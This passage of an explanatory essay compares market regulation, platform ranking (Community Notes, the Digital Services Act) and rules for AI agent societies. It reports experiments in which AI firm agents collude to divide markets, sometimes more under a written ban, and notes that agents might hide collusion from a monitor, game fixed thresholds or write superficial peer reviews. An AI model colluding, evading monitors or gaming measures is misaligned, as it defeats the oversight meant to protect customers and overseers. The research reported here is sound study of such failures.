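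The tax doesn't have to be exactly right to help. If it is t pounds a load, the remaining loss is ½ × (t − 30)² pounds. A tax of £20 leaves a loss of £50. But a tax of £60 leaves a loss of £450, as much as no tax, because the farmers give up fertiliser that was worth more than the harm it did.

Platforms are harder to tax in this way. A chemist can measure fertiliser in a river, but people disagree about which posts are harmful, and there is no agreed price for the harm an insulting post does. Platform designers have therefore looked for ways to rank content without such a price.

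### Ranking by agreement between opposing groups

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known working example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects the notes that everyone sees.

X has published the method. In its basic form, the software predicts how user u will rate note n on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

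predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is higher for users who tend to rate everything as helpful. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale that the software works out from past ratings. Users who like the same notes end up near each other. Nobody labels the scale, but it often resembles the political left-right spectrum. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, the user and the note are on the same side, which raises the rating the software predicts.

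The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for this. The software chooses all the numbers to fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming large on little evidence. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if iₙ is at least 0.4.

Suppose 80 users on one side and 20 on the other rate two notes. The baseline μ is 0.2, iᵤ is zero for everyone, and fᵤ is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. (This example ignores the penalty.)

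| | Larger side approves | Smaller side approves | All raters | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but only Note B appears. The larger side can't get a note published just by having more people.

In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and his colleagues estimated the effect of published notes, using about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a public note with combinations of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than expected. Over the post's whole life, however, the reductions were only about 12% and 13%. Most of the reposting had already happened by the time the note appeared.

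An earlier study by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter introduced the notes widely, and suggested that the notes came too late. The two studies' findings are compatible. Notes can greatly reduce engagement with the posts that get them quickly and still have little effect across the platform, because most misleading posts never get a public note.

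Agreement between opponents also isn't the same as truth. If both sides believe a rumour, a note repeating it may pass, while an accurate note that embarrasses one side may fail. The method can also miss a small group whose views don't fit the main divide. And X uses it to choose notes, not to order the whole feed, so these results don't show what would happen if a company ranked every post this way. (In the simulated platform of Larooij and Törnberg, a form of bridging helped only modestly.)

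### Rules for groups of AI agents

Designers can test a set of rules on AI agents before people depend on it. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four AI buyers and four AI sellers trade under five sets of market rules, with the same values and costs each time. The best possible trades were worth 120 a round. The agents achieved 88.6% of this when everyone submitted sealed bids and a program matched them, and 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

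Choosing the market's rules also meant choosing which side gained more. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices but only 14.3% when buyers did, because the side that named the price tended to make generous offers. The best rules differed between models. Gemini achieved all the possible gains with sealed bids but only 35.2% in a continuous auction, where Claude Sonnet achieved 81.4%.

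Pierucci and colleagues want alignment researchers to spend less effort on instructions that agents will obey and more on creating conditions in which obeying is an agent's best choice. They propose a public rulebook that lists what agents may do, what happens if they break a rule and how they can return to good standing. Software would watch the agents, apply the penalties and keep a permanent record. The agents don't have to care about the rules, as long as they expect to lose by breaking them. Penalties must be larger if the software often misses offences, as in the ten farmers' agreement about pumps.

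Pierucci and colleagues tested this on pairs of AI firms that made the same two products. Left alone, such firms often divide the market, with each mostly making one product. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second added a written ban to each firm's instructions. In the third, a monitor looked for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended the firm for a few rounds.

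| | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban's small effect could have been due to chance, and firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties worked much better, though the firms didn't comply just from reading the rules. The monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

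The researchers measured collusion mainly by the same signs the monitor punished, which were how specialised the firms were and how much of each market one firm controlled. Firms that had learned to hide their collusion from the monitor would also have looked honest in the results. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents might game fixed thresholds. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) adds that studies of this kind are heavily restricted, often to two agents. In a different setting, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that penalties didn't reliably end collusion once it had formed, but removing its cause did.

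Agents can also write their own rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave groups of five agents a shared fishery for 12 rounds. The agents could propose laws as short computer programs, see what each law would do and vote on it. When fish were plentiful, no agent starved in 75% of runs for groups with laws, compared with 52.5% for groups without. With 40 runs of each and several comparisons, the difference could still be due to chance.

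When the lake could eventually feed only four agents, laws hardly helped. Groups succeeded in 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without. Agents often proposed removing a member, but the others usually voted against it. When Rehm repeatedly put one such law to agents, they approved it 8% of the time if the ballot named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time if the removal came later and the ballot showed no immediate effect. As with the club's feed, whoever wrote the ballot strongly influenced the result. Giving the group some savings at the start raised success to 27.5%, and agents then almost never proposed removing anyone.

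Other proposals are broader and have less evidence behind them. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) suggests seven principles and applies them to AI agents that do scientific research. For example, agents would have to review other agents' papers before submitting their own, and reviewers would come from different model families to make shared mistakes less likely. He runs an experimental journal based on some of these ideas but hasn't yet reported results from it.

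*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists 64 functions that a society of AI agents on the open internet would need, such as settling disputes. By Ruan's own scoring, one large network of agents had at most 19% of them. The figure depends on a sociological theory about what every society needs. Ruan also accepts that having the right institutions wouldn't make agents obey them.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

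The European Union already regulates large platforms as systems. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

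The companies must consider how their ranking algorithms contribute to these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Act names kinds of harm but doesn't specify how much of each is acceptable. The company sets an initial target, which auditors and the Commission can then dispute. This allows for differences between platforms, but it lets a company start with a definition of risk that suits it.

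Enforcement has been quickest where the Commission could point to a particular feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users rewards for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't assessed the risks beforehand. TikTok soon suspended the rewards, and 105 days after the case began it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU.

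The case against X took longer. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, its first fine under the Act. It thought X's paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts X had verified, and it objected to obstacles facing people who wanted to examine X's advertising or study its public data. The Commission didn't have to show that X's ranking algorithm had harmed anyone to impose the fine.

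In February 2026 the Commission addressed ranking more directly, in a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It cited endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and highly personalised recommendations. The finding is not a final decision, and TikTok has a chance to reply.

It is much easier to prove that a company has withheld data than that its feed has damaged public debate. Experiments on feeds tend to find small effects, and some harms may take years to appear. Better access to data will help, but the Act doesn't entitle researchers to run the experiment they most need, which is to change a platform's ranking for whole communities.

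### Training, testing and shutting down

Developers train an AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it until its behaviour improves. A government can't adjust the people in a market in this way, and most people would object if it tried. It can only change what they gain or lose from their choices, as the fertiliser tax does. A platform is in between, since engineers can retrain its ranking algorithm overnight, but creators and users may take months to react.

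Developers can also test a model before releasing it by running copies of it on thousands of tasks, but nobody can copy a market. A government can try a tax in one region, simulate it or study similar taxes elsewhere, though people in the trial region may shop across the border and people elsewhere may behave differently. One advantage of markets is that researchers can ask participants why they did something. Their answers may be incomplete, but people have far more experience judging such answers than interpreting the numbers inside a neural network.

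If a model misbehaves, its developer can usually switch it off or go back to an earlier version. The nearest equivalent for a market is a ban on the product. Banning a dangerous pesticide may be reasonable, but closing the whole food market would be a catastrophe. The Digital Services Act allows a court to suspend access to a platform temporarily as a last resort, though users would lose contact with friends and customers. Regulators can more easily have one feature withdrawn, as they did with TikTok's rewards.

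Markets and platforms have no real counterpart to restoring an earlier version of an AI model. X could restore its 2022 ranking code, but people would still follow the accounts they have found since then. Likewise, abolishing a tax doesn't bring back a factory that the tax drove out of business.

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes making AI models more like markets. He compares current training to a city without laws, where police officers have to correct every misdeed. He would instead build a model from separate parts that compete for computing power, with rules that penalise whichever part behaves badly. The theory is untested, and Chai doesn't claim that it would remove the need for human oversight. He hopes only to make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable", and a realistic goal for a market is about the same.

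### Correcting the correctors

Regulators are also part of a system that no one designed as a whole. Governments, members of the European Parliament and the Commission bargained over the Digital Services Act while companies lobbied all of them. Correcting one emergent process with another may seem pointless.

But an imperfect regulator can still help. Suppose fertiliser makers lobby the government into setting the tax at £15 instead of £30. The loss falls from £450 to £112.50, so a tax at half the right rate achieves three-quarters of the possible benefit. Stronger lobbying could make regulation worse than none, though. If the makers win a subsidy of £10 a load, the farmers buy 90 loads and the loss rises to £800.

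A regulator is useful partly because it makes different mistakes from the market. The people who fish have no effect on the price of fertiliser, but they can complain to an official, vote or go to court. Courts and voters can also correct the official. These checks are weaker if the same companies influence the official, the courts and the voters. Kulveit and his colleagues see this danger in institutions that no longer depend on people.

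### When people learn the measure

The fertiliser tax applies to each load bought, because loads are easy to count. Farmers might switch to untaxed slurry, which also washes into the river. Fertiliser sales would then fall to 50 loads as planned, but the fish might still die. Taxing the pollution itself would avoid this, but a sensor in the river can't show whose field it came from.

Community Notes has a similar weakness, because volunteers could spend months rating notes while pretending to be on opposing sides, then all support the same misleading note. A company can also write a risk assessment that satisfies its auditors without making its feed safer. Törnberg expects some agents to write superficial reviews if reviewing earns them the right to publish.

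A partial remedy is to judge success by a measure that doesn't trigger rewards or penalties, since such measures stay useful only while nobody's pay depends on them. In the experiment with AI firms, the researchers could have focused on how much customers paid. In the valley, the government could count fish. A platform could survey randomly chosen users about whether they are glad they spent time on the site.

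Regulators could also keep some tests secret, or change them often. But people have a reasonable claim to know which rules they must follow, and a company can't easily challenge a penalty based on a secret test. One compromise is to publish the rule and keep only the timing of inspections secret, as restaurant inspectors do.

### Who gets to choose

Whoever chooses the target gains power over everyone the system affects. A government that could order platforms to protect "civic discourse" might use that power against its critics. American officials condemned the fine on X as an attack on American companies, although it concerned deception and access to data rather than anyone's opinions.

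Leaving the platform alone doesn't remove this power. X's owner and engineers already decide what its ranking algorithm rewards, and users can't vote them out. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) describes similar decisions inside AI companies about who judges a model's answers, what guidelines they follow and what happens when they disagree. These choices affect the model's values even if the company publishes the model's data and code.

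Laukkonen and colleagues favour many legitimate centres of oversight over a single authority. For a platform, a parliament could specify the harms, an independent body could measure them, users could choose between several feeds, and courts could hear appeals. This is slower, and the bodies will sometimes contradict one another, but a bad choice by one of them does less damage and the others can object.

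Technical research can't make the choice for them. As Törnberg notes, an experiment can show whether AI agents keep to an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. In the valley, a chemist can work out how much fertiliser reaches the river, and an economist can estimate what the dead fish were worth. If farmers outnumber the people who fish, a vote may still go against the tax, and the people who fish will then need a court that can award them damages.
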